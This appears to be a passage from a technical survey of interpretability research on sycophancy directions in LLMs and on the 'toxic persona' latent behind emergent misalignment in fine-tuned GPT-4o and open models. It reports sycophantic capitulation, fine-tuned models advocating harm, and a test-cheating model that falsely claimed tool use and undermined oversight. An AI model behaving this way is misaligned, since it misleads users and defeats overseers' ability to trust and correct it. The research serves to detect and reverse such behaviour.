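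## Sycophancy: separate directions, and models where none was found

Sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy, is harder to study than refusal because it cannot be identified from the wording of a reply alone. The reply "I think 18 − 12 = 5" is sycophantic if the user has just claimed that the answer is 5 and the model would otherwise have answered 6. If the user claims 6 and the model answers 6, it is also agreeing, but correctly. An experimenter who compares agreeing replies with disagreeing ones will therefore find a direction for agreement in general, whether or not the model has a separate direction for agreeing with falsehoods.

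### Separating two kinds of agreement

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tried to separate sycophantic agreement, which they define as repeating a user's false claim, from genuine agreement, which is repeating a true one. They also studied sycophantic praise, such as calling a mathematics professor brilliant for asking what 18 − 12 is. They used examples from simple arithmetic and eight sets of facts, and varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts when the user gave no opinion, and where it gave the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next best.

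For each behavior, they computed a difference-in-means direction from activations at the end of the reply. They judged each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a random example with the behavior has a larger projection onto the direction than a random example without the behavior. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. Between layers 20 and 30, the two behaviors became almost perfectly separable, and the cosine fell to about 0.07 at layer 25 before partly recovering. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions throughout. Four other models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

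However, two ordinary features could produce this pattern without any feature for sycophancy. Suppose that a vector A represents agreement with the user, that a vector T at right angles to it represents the truth of the answer, and that the opposite of each has a minus sign. The four possible replies then have these activations:

- Genuine agreement: A + T
- Sycophantic agreement: A − T
- Correct disagreement: −A + T
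- Incorrect disagreement: −A − T

If all four are equally common, the difference in means is a multiple of A + T for genuine agreement and of A − T for sycophantic agreement. The cosine between the two is

(‖A‖² − ‖T‖²) / (‖A‖² + ‖T‖²)

The cosine is close to 1 while T is small and reaches 0 when T is as long as A. It would therefore fall as observed if the model represented agreement in early layers and the truth of the answer only later. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty, and their geometric results fit this simpler account.

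### Selectivity and its limits

To find out whether the behaviors can change independently, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered along each direction and measured two changes in percentage points: the change in the target behavior and the largest change in either of the others. Selectivity is the ratio

s = Δtarget / max(1, Δother)

The 1 in the denominator prevents a tiny side effect from producing a very large ratio. In Qwen3 30B, steering changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 points and the most affected other behavior by 1.0, averaged over the layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the changes were 7.1 and 0.6.

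These results are weaker evidence for separate directions than they appear, because the knowledge filter left an unsteered model that agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering toward sycophantic agreement could hardly raise agreement with true claims, and steering away from genuine agreement could hardly lower agreement with false claims. A single direction for agreement in general would have produced much the same selectivity. However, steering stayed selective after the researchers removed the directions of the other two behaviors from the activations, which is evidence against a single direction. It is not evidence against directions that combine agreement (A) and truth (T), because A − T and A + T can be at right angles.

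TruthfulQA is a better test because the model's behavior has more room to change. In the version the researchers used, the user suggests an answer, for example that there is a secret military base under Denver Airport. Without steering, Qwen3 30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of replies and with true claims in 6.2%. They applied no knowledge filter and steered at one layer.

| Steering | Change in sycophantic agreement | Change in genuine agreement |
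|---|---|---|
| Away from sycophantic agreement | −4.5 points | −0.2 points |
| Toward sycophantic agreement | +2.9 points | +0.1 points |
| Away from genuine agreement | −0.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Toward genuine agreement | +0.9 points | +2.9 points |

The reported selectivities are 4.5 for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 for genuine agreement. Since every side effect was below one point, these ratios equal the sizes of the main effects. The two kinds of agreement moved separately, but in the best result, the model still agreed with misinformation in 45.3% of replies.

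SYCON-Bench tests a different situation, in which users build a false assumption into a conversation and keep pressing it over several turns. With directions computed from labeled replies in this benchmark, steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model stop challenging the assumption 0.26 turns earlier, on a scale from 0 to 5. Steering along the genuine-agreement direction changed that point by only 0.02 turns. The first effect is 13 times the second, mainly because the second is so small. The two directions had similar effects on the number of times the model reversed its position, which rose by 0.14 with the sycophantic-agreement direction and 0.10 with the genuine-agreement direction.

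### A direction for agreement in general

A vector meant to reduce sycophancy may also reduce agreement with true statements, and a test that includes only false or contested claims cannot detect this. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, therefore presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of each of 25 topics. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats has no stable opinion. For topics with a settled answer, such as the shape of the Earth, the response to the true statement shows whether steering also reduces justified agreement.

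The steering vector was the average activation before disagreeing replies minus the average before agreeing ones. It reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, but also agreement with correct statements on the factual topics by 14%. Agreement started at almost the same level in both groups, 93% and 96%. Buchan concludes that the vector captures agreement in general but affects some kinds of agreement far more than others.

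Buchan could predict the size of the effect from the unsteered model's behavior. For each topic, he took the lower of the two agreement rates, which is high only if the model agrees with both sides. This number had a correlation of 0.88 with the effect of steering, and of 0.84 on 12 new topics. One explanation he raises is that the measure reflects how shallow the agreement is. If the model's preference for "yes" over "no" has a strength of 1 on pets and 5 on the shape of the Earth, a push of 2 toward "no" reverses only the answer on pets, even though it acts on both answers equally.

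Buchan also found that the activations for sycophantic and factual agreement vary along largely different directions, while the steering vector projects about equally onto both sets. He describes the distinction as readable from the activations but not writable through them. His experiment supports only a narrower claim, because he computed the vector by contrasting agreement with disagreement, never one kind of agreement with the other. The two sets also cover different topics, which might explain some of the difference in their activations.

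The prompt had an even larger effect than steering. The 93% agreement came from a prompt that told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and share its genuine opinion. Agreement on the same topics was 5% with a neutral prompt and 2% with a prompt that cast the model as an expert. Much of the measured sycophancy may therefore be compliance with the instruction to act as a friend. The vector's side effect also occurred under the neutral prompt, where steering at half the original strength lowered agreement with correct statements from 100% to 70%.

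### Facts, opinions and differences between models

Models may also represent giving in on a fact differently from giving in on an opinion. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared conversations in which a model corrects a false claim and then accepts it with ones in which it stays neutral and then adopts the user's opinion. In Gemma 3 12B, the steering vectors for the two behaviors had a cosine of 0.84, and probes trained on one kind of sycophancy detected the other with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine was −0.11 and the probes reached only 0.61 to 0.70.

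The researchers also reduced sycophancy more by using a separate vector for each kind, with its own strength, than by using one vector computed from both. In Llama, the single vector lowered opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many replies became unclassifiable, while separate vectors lowered it to 7%. Factual sycophancy fell only slightly further, from 11% with the single vector to 9% with separate ones.

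In the same experiment, the direction that best separated sycophantic from other replies accounted for 84.7% of the variance in Llama's activations but only 0.1% in Gemma's, yet probes detected sycophancy at least as well in Gemma. A search for the directions of greatest variance would probably miss Gemma's direction, while a labeled comparison finds it easily. The Llama figure may overstate sycophancy's share, because it includes all variation along that direction, whether or not it concerns sycophancy.

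### Testing for a direction before the reply

Vennemeyer et al. and Baez et al. read activations at the end of a reply, when the model has already agreed or disagreed. Predicting whether it will give in is harder. Aamir and Bin Adil tried this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). They asked the models trivia questions, then challenged each answer with plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal or the opinion of other people. When the first answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time.

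The researchers recorded the activation just before the second reply. For each question on which the model had held firm in some conversations and switched in others, they subtracted the average activation when it held firm from the average when it switched, then averaged these differences over questions. Comparing within each question prevents the direction from merely separating hard questions from easy ones.

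To avoid finding a direction by accident, they scored each question with a direction computed from the other questions, since conversations about the same question are nearly identical. They also repeated the procedure with the outcomes shuffled within each question, to see how high the AUROC could get by chance. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to separate prompts with a challenge from prompts without one. A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. They planned to ablate only directions that passed.

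A pilot with 52 conversations shows why these precautions are needed. The direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the conversations used to compute it, but only 0.53 on held-out questions. The activations had about 30 times as many dimensions as there were conversations, so a difference in means could separate almost any two groups of those conversations.

With the full data, the AUROC was 0.582 in Qwen, slightly above the shuffled-label threshold of 0.574 but far below 0.70. Llama's 0.548 was below both thresholds. The positive control reached 1.000 in both models. Decoding therefore failed, and the researchers did not run the ablation. Their result rules out a strong linear predictor at that position, at least with this method and amount of data, but it does not show that steering would have failed. The positive control was also easy, because an extra message changes the prompt's length and format,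 so it shows that the procedure works but not that it would detect a weak signal.

### Larger models

A follow-up paper, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), applied nearly the same protocol to eight models, with 568 questions and five wordings of each kind of challenge. It ablated the direction in three of the models and measured how often those models still changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

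| Model | AUROC on held-out questions | Change in switches after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.678 | Not reported |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.617 | Not reported |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.720 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.569 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.655 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |

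Only the three largest models passed the 0.70 threshold. In Qwen 7B, ablation reduced wrong switches by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. Ablating the refusal direction, by comparison, removes most refusals of harmful requests. In Llama 8B, ablation had no detectable effect, even though the model had passed the threshold.

Aamir and Bin Adil infer that a direction's AUROC predicts whether ablating it will change behavior. Three models are too few to establish this, and the confidence interval for Qwen 1.5B includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen 7B. The contrast between Qwen 7B and Llama 8B is clearer, but it could reflect a difference between the two model families. Llama also produced repetitive text in 13% of the conversations in this test, with or without the ablation. The researchers did not run the ablation on Qwen 14B, which would have been a useful fourth case.

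### Decoding a behavior and controlling it

Even a high AUROC would not guarantee control over the behavior. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes to distinguish replies in which a model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it defended one. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate. The researchers then steered against the probe's direction, and also steered inside selected attention heads, the parallel units that carry out the attention step. The table gives the share of initially correct TruthfulQA answers that became wrong after a challenge.

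| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |

The nearly perfect probe in Gemma's residual stream gave no useful control. The attention heads worked better, especially in Llama, although random directions also had some effect there. In Gemma, the benefit on other question sets was 7.6 points on MMLU but less than one point on ARC, a set of science questions. In Llama, it was 5.1 points on MMLU and 6.7 on ARC, far less than on TruthfulQA.

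One reason for such a gap is that a probe can detect a consequence of the behavior. Once the model has begun to apologize, its activations contain information about the apology, and a probe can use this to identify the reply as sycophantic. Changing that information does not necessarily affect whatever made the model give in.

Another reason is that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction the activation moves when that feature changes. Suppose one entry of an activation is s + n and another is n, where s drives the behavior and n is unrelated to it. A probe can read s exactly by subtracting the second entry from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But increasing s alone moves the activation along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) raises s by 2 and also lowers n by 1. A difference in means would find (1, 0) if n has the same average in both groups.

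A difference in means still depends on the choice of examples. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares several such vectors for giving in on multiple-choice questions. The most effective one came from replies to which the researchers had added an explicit statement of agreement or disagreement, such as an apology for a mistake. That vector also kept the model's text the most coherent. It probably represents the language of conceding as well as the decision to concede.

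Directions extracted for other purposes can also control sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used a public library of role vectors. Each vector is a model's average activation while playing a role minus its average activation as the default assistant. They compared these with a vector built specifically for sycophancy from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They tested the vectors on philosophy questions where the user had stated an opinion, and measured how strongly the model preferred the matching answer by the difference in log-probability between the two options.

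Vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate had on average 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. The cosine between each role vector and the targeted vector was below 0.17 in magnitude. Qwen still answered all 16 factual test questions correctly when steered with the skeptic or judge vector, so the steering did not simply make the model contradict everything.

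The 98% figure overstates how well the roles match the targeted vector. In Qwen, random vectors of the same strength produced about 40% of the roles' average effect, and more than half of the targeted vector's effect at its own setting. The judge vector lowered the log-probability difference almost as much as the targeted vector did, but it reduced the share of sycophantic choices by only 4.4 points, compared with 20.9 for the targeted vector. Random vectors had much less effect in Gemma, so the 68% there is stronger evidence. The roles' names also didn't reliably predict which steering direction would reduce sycophancy. Steering toward the scientist and contrarian roles reduced it in Gemma, but in Qwen it took steering away from them.

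Kelkar and colleagues point out that these nearly perpendicular vectors may still act through the same later computation, as the directions in a refusal cone may. The vectors' success also doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses them when it gives in to the user.

### What "sycophancy is a direction" can mean

There is strong evidence that completed sycophantic replies differ consistently from other replies, with AUROCs above 0.9 in several models. The evidence that one direction predicts sycophancy before the reply is much weaker. Aamir and Bin Adil found AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.78 across their two studies. Buchan reached 0.81 on held-out topics, but he was predicting agreement of any kind. No experiment yet supports the claim that one direction controls sycophancy as the refusal direction controls refusal. Steering often changes the rate of sycophancy, but the clearest ablation result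 was a reduction of only a quarter, in one model.

Model size explains part of the disagreement between studies. Within the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the same protocol gave its best results in models with at least 7 billion parameters. But Vennemeyer and colleagues separated the behaviors in a model with 4 billion parameters, and Genadi and colleagues trained an almost perfect probe in another model of that size. The timing of the measurement explains these cases better, because it is easier to recognize agreement that the model has already written than to predict it.

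Differences in how studies define sycophancy explain more of the disagreement. Accepting a false sum, yielding to an emotional appeal and agreeing that cats are better than dogs may depend on different computations, and evidence from Llama 3.1 8B suggests that some do. The effect of a challenge also varies by model. In Aamir and Bin Adil's follow-up, plain doubt changed more correct answers than emotional appeals did in Qwen 7B, but fewer in Llama 8B. Their method averages over all four kinds of challenge, so it could miss directions specific to one.

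A general direction for agreement is therefore better established than a direction for sycophancy. It remains unclear whether the sycophancy direction is more than a combination of agreement and falsehood. In Gemma 3 4B, steering attention heads toward truthfulness made answers more accurate but did not make the model abandon correct answers less often, which counts against the simplest version of that account. A direct test would remove separately measured directions for agreement and truth from the sycophancy direction, then check whether steering along the remainder still changes how often the model gives in.

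## The misaligned persona found in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning can also change behavior unrelated to the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that advocated enslaving humans. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and it did not occur after training on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational. The framing of the exchange therefore matters as well as the code, perhaps because it changes what the answer implies about the assistant's character.

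In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI traced much of the change to a few directions in GPT-4o's activations. The most influential is one they call the toxic persona.

### Bad advice in eight domains

To find out whether the effect was specific to code, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. It also wrote a correct, an obviously incorrect and a subtly incorrect answer to each question. For a user who gets nosebleeds after a sauna, the obviously incorrect answer recommends more time in the sauna, while the subtly incorrect one recommends a daily low-dose aspirin beforehand to thin the blood. The code data had a secure and an insecure version. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o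 on each dataset, updating all its weights.

The researchers tested the copies on 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded each answer for intent to harm or control people and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers above a fixed threshold. They replaced incoherent, off-topic and absurd answers with newly sampled ones.

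The original GPT-4o scored 0%. Copies trained on obviously incorrect answers about math, science, health or cars scored 56% to 62%, and copies trained on subtly incorrect answers about the same subjects scored 60% to 71%. The copy trained on insecure code scored about 20%. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment. The results were similar for a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so emergent misalignment is not simply a loss of refusal training.

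The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, after reinforcement learning rewarded it for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information about how to behave than a written example does. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that training activated a representation the model already had. The retrained model sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

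### Comparing models through a shared dictionary

To find that representation, the researchers used one sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, a method they call model diffing. They ran about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text through the GPT-4o base model, which had only been pretrained, and trained the SAE on activations from the middle layer. The SAE has 2.1 million latents. For each token, it keeps the 64 strongest and sets the rest to 0, instead of penalizing the latents' total strength.

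Every model's activations pass through the same dictionary, so latent 10 is the same direction in all of them, and researchers can compare its average strength across models. The method cannot detect an entirely new direction created by fine-tuning, because the dictionary would have no entry for it.

Wang and colleagues measured each latent's average strength on the 44 evaluation prompts in nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously incorrect advice. They subtracted the latent's average in the original model, averaged the differences over the nine models, and ranked the latents by how much they had risen. Each latent's number is its position in this ranking.

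A latent can rise without influencing the behavior, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They added the latent's direction at every token with a strength of 0.4, where 1 is the typical length of an activation at that layer. For the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment, they then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest one that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The ten most effective latents were these:

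| Latent | Text that activates it | Misalignment score of steered GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic speech by morally questionable characters | 57% |
| 89 | Sarcastic bad advice | 43% |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech | 38% |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 23% |
| 340 | Descriptions of what not to do | 15% |
| 274 | Conflict in fan fiction | 9% |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | 8% |
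| 249 | Understatement | 7% |
| 269 | Scathing reviews | 6% |
| 573 | First-person narrative | 6% |

Nine latents had larger increases in activation than latent 10, but none of them is among the ten most effective at producing misalignment. The three strongest sarcasm latents also produced a good deal of misalignment, so latent 10 is the strongest of a small group of latents with this effect.

The researchers also ran the reverse test, subtracting latent 10's direction in the misaligned models. Misalignment fell by different amounts across the models. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that it almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

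The latents also differ in the kind of misbehavior they cause. On a wider set of prompts, steering with latent 10 led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts in 54% of cases but never to state incorrect facts. The models trained on bad advice gave factually incorrect answers in 61% to 92% of cases. Latent 10 therefore reproduces much of the broad misbehavior but not the narrower habit of giving incorrect answers, which the training taught. Latent 31 produced factual errors in 22% of cases. No single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehavior of any fine-tuned model.

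### Why the latent looks like a persona

Several kinds of evidence support the label "toxic persona" for latent 10. In pretraining text, the latent is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime pilots joking about the buildings they had shelled. In chats, it is most active on offensive passages and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions). Its direction raises the probability of words related to killing and attacks, and GPT-4o answers like a comically evil character when steered with it.

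A direction for harmful content in general might behave similarly. To test whether the latent was such a direction, Wang and colleagues compared jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character with jailbreaks that use other tricks, such as presenting the request as historical research. The latent's peak activation separated the character jailbreaks from the others with an AUROC of 0.93, and from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96. The latent evidently responds to something about the character as well as to harmful subject matter.

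A persona would also explain why narrow training has broad effects. The base model may have learned from fiction and online arguments that people who give reckless medical advice tend to be reckless or cruel in other ways. If so, fine-tuning could make bad medical advice more likely by strengthening the representation of such a person, which would also make that person's other traits more likely to appear.

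The researchers tested one step of this explanation by steering the original model with latent 10 and measuring its loss on the fine-tuning sets. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training can therefore fit the incorrect advice better by strengthening the latent. The experiment doesn't establish that gradient descent strengthens it directly, since the latent could also rise because of changes to other representations.

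The interpretation is based on the examples where the latent is most active, so it is less certain for moderate activations. A smaller rise after fine-tuning might reflect something less specific, such as a willingness to break norms.

### A latent that ranking by activation can miss

Choosing the candidates by how much they rose could have excluded latents with a larger effect on behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. For a latent with direction d, their estimate is

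δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over a large set of prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on that answer. The first factor measures how much more likely the answer would become if the activation moved along d. The second measures how far along d the activation lies, compared with the average. If g·d is −0.5 and the projection is 3 above average, the attribution is 1.5. A latent with a steeper gradient of −2 gets an attribution of 0 if its projection is exactly average, because the activation is no further along that latent's direction than usual, even though moving along it would make the answer more likely.

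They applied the method to a model trained on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts. The 100 latents whose attribution differed most between the two answers included more that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment than the 100 whose activation had changed most. The method needs only one model, but someone has to label examples of the behavior.

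The top latent responds to heated political argument, and steering with it makes the model's answers provocative and aggressive. It raised misalignment by 53%, more than any other candidate in that experiment. The same latent ranked first in a separate study of a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately, a behavior close to sycophancy. There, it raised such validation by 40%. One direction can therefore influence two behaviors that seem different, so it is risky to infer from steering that a direction is specific to one behavior.

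### Telling misaligned models from aligned ones

The rise in latent 10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the code and advice datasets that Wang and colleagues compared. Some of the top latents could separate them fairly accurately using a single prompt. However, the researchers had found these latents through a ranking based on nine of the same misaligned models. The models trained on subtly incorrect advice are a fairer test, although they differ from the others only in how obvious the errors are.

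Models trained in other ways are harder to classify. Some models trained on human-written text received misalignment scores above 0 while latent 10 stayed mostly inactive. Their answers were often barely coherent, so the researchers doubt that these are cases of emergent misalignment. Latent 10 became more active in a copy of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests, even though that copy scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts. On other tests, it behaved worse than a copy trained on honest solutions. It claimed to have used tools it lacked in 17.8% of cases, compared with 6.6%, and undermined oversight in 45.7%, compared with 22.9%.

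The latent's activation can also rise before misalignment appears in the model's answers. The researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples in varying proportions, using 6,000 in total each time. Misalignment became noticeable once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the activation of latent 10 had already risen substantially when only 5% was bad. A developer could use this rise as a warning if harmless changes in the training data do not often cause a similar one.

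### Reversing the change

Misaligned models needed very little further training to behave well again. Wang and colleagues continued training the insecure-code model on correct examples, in steps of four examples each:

| Examples seen | Misalignment, secure code | Misalignment, correct health advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 20 | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| 40 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| 80 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
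| 120 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The 0.1% misalignment that remained after training on secure code came from one ambiguous answer. Elsewhere the paper reports that 200 examples are enough to suppress misalignment completely, still far fewer than the 6,000 that caused it.

Retraining on health advice worked even though the advice contains no code, which suggests that it restored something general. But it did not fully reverse the original training. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and latent 10's activation fell but did not return to its original level.

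OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, identifies a possible counterpart to the toxic persona by ranking latents by how much their activation fell after training on bad advice. The latent that fell most is active on clear, instructional text and at the start of the assistant's replies. Steering toward it lowered both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model. Steering the original model away from latents like this one caused little misalignment, so losing the assistant persona probably does not produce malicious behavior by itself.

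### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two Gemma models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. They then compared it with a copy trained on good answers from the same domain, rather than with the original model, to remove changes caused by the subject matter.

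They used rank-32 LoRA, whereas Wang and colleagues changed all of GPT-4o's weights. The training method can matter. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuning with LoRA activated a misaligned persona and full fine-tuning did not.

The researchers read descriptions of the 200 latents that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most. Most had no obvious connection to alignment, but some concerned jailbreaks, sarcasm or manipulation. They steered each model with about 30 promising latents and kept incoherent answers to at most 10%.

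| Model | Misalignment after fine-tuning, by domain | Misalignment when steered with the best latent | Latents that induced misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.4–35.0% | 62.1% | 9 of 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7–27.5% | 35.0% | 7 of 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9–27.1% | 24.6% | 4 of 33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7–26.7% | 16.3% | 5 of 25 |

Only Gemma 3 has a leading latent as dominant as the one in GPT-4o, and Gemma's latent also responds to jailbreaks that ask for an evil or uncensored assistant. The best latent in Llama responds to propagandistic praise, and the best one in Qwen responds to Machiavellian strategy. An earlier study that selected latents differently also found three of Llama's four effective latents and one of Qwen's, so these are unlikely to be artifacts of one selection method.

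How much a latent's activation had risen did not predict how well it steered. Latents picked at random from the 200 with the largest rises almost never produced coherent misalignment, averaging 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 2.22% and 3.28% for the chosen candidates. The descriptions identified the useful latents within that group.

Suppressing misalignment sometimes required different latents than producing it did. Steering against Qwen's best latent failed to correct the misaligned models across domains, which suggests their misbehavior had another source. Steering against one of Gemma 2's latents lowered misalignment to nearly 1% across the domains. Restoring latents whose activation had fallen was similarly effective. In the models trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a Llama latent for statements about the assistant's role lowered misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%,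 and strengthening a Qwen latent for warnings about safety and consent lowered it from 20.7% to 2.5%.

Vetter and colleagues also tried to cause emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on web documents that strongly activated some of these latents. Lightly edited human text raised misalignment to at most 4.6%, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. When a language model used the same documents to write new questions and answers, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Harmful subject matter alone was not enough, and the question-and-answer format or the uniform style of model-written text seems to help fine-tuning activate the persona.

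### How the latent measures up

The evidence that latent 10 controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o is strong but less complete than the evidence for the refusal direction. Wang and colleagues subtracted the direction from the misaligned models rather than ablating it, and used the largest subtraction that kept the answers coherent. If fine-tuning raised the average projection from 1 to 3, subtracting 2 would restore the original value, but subtracting 10 would leave a projection of −7, which neither the original nor the fine-tuned model normally has. Misalignment might then disappear even if the rise had not caused it. The assistant latent illustrates the problem, since a strong push toward ordinary helpful text also suppresses misalignment.

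Steering reveals little about salience. A vector with strength 0.4, added at right angles to an activation of typical length, supplies about 14% of the squared length of the sum, which is a large share for one feature. OpenAI acknowledges that steered answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly. The ranking shows that the latent's rise was among the largest in the dictionary, but the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so there were few other changes to compare it with.

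Wang and colleagues found the latent by using prompts that elicited the misbehavior for the ranking, so they had to know about the misbehavior first. They therefore repeated the ranking with 100 random examples from each fine-tuning set. The four most effective latents ranked between 45th and 73rd, so someone who read descriptions of the top 100 could have noticed them. Testing which of those 100 mattered would still have required some idea of what misbehavior to look for. Longer and more varied post-training would also change many more latents, and the researchers expect that a dictionary trained on the base model might then no longer be enough.

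SAEs are designed to separate features whose directions overlap, so a separate entry in the dictionary is not evidence that a feature's direction is isolated. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4o's activations, but if they had 16,384 entries, there would be about 128 latents for every dimension, and most of them would have to overlap. Consistent with this, the sarcasm latents point in more similar directions than random latents do, although they are not duplicates. A claim that latent 10 resists superposition would require comparing its overlap with the model's other features to that of a typical direction learned in pretraining, and nobody has measured this.

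## When fine-tuning uses the misaligned persona and when it does not

Wang and colleagues trained all of GPT-4o's weights on insecure code, and the model became broadly misaligned. The same data and kind of training had almost no such effect on an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt compare full fine-tuning of this model with LoRA and find that only LoRA spreads misalignment beyond code. They argue that training uses the persona direction when doing so is an easy way to lower the loss. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) explain the spread as a side effect of superposition, because strengthening one feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it.

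### The same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt used the insecure code examples from Betley and colleagues, with secure solutions as a control. Every run started from the same weights and passed through the data once. They asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. They counted an answer as misaligned if a second language model judged it coherent and clearly misaligned.

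| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers, chat model | Misaligned answers, base model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 3.41% | 1.84% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.34% | 0.06% |

The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning held up across training runs with four random seeds. Insecure code produced clearly more misalignment than secure code with LoRA, but the two did not differ detectably with full fine-tuning.

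Models trained on code often answer in code, even when someone tells them "I feel bored", and this could hide misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt therefore also measured the activations, which do not depend on the form of the answer. They computed a persona direction as the difference between the mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then averaged each model's activations on a fixed set of prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and measured the cosine between the change in this average and the persona direction.

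They repeated the LoRA training at four ranks, once each. (The rank-32 run here gave 5.1%, whereas the 3.41% above pools several runs.)

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Cosine of shift with persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | +0.17 |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | Not reported |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | +0.11 |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | +0.05 |

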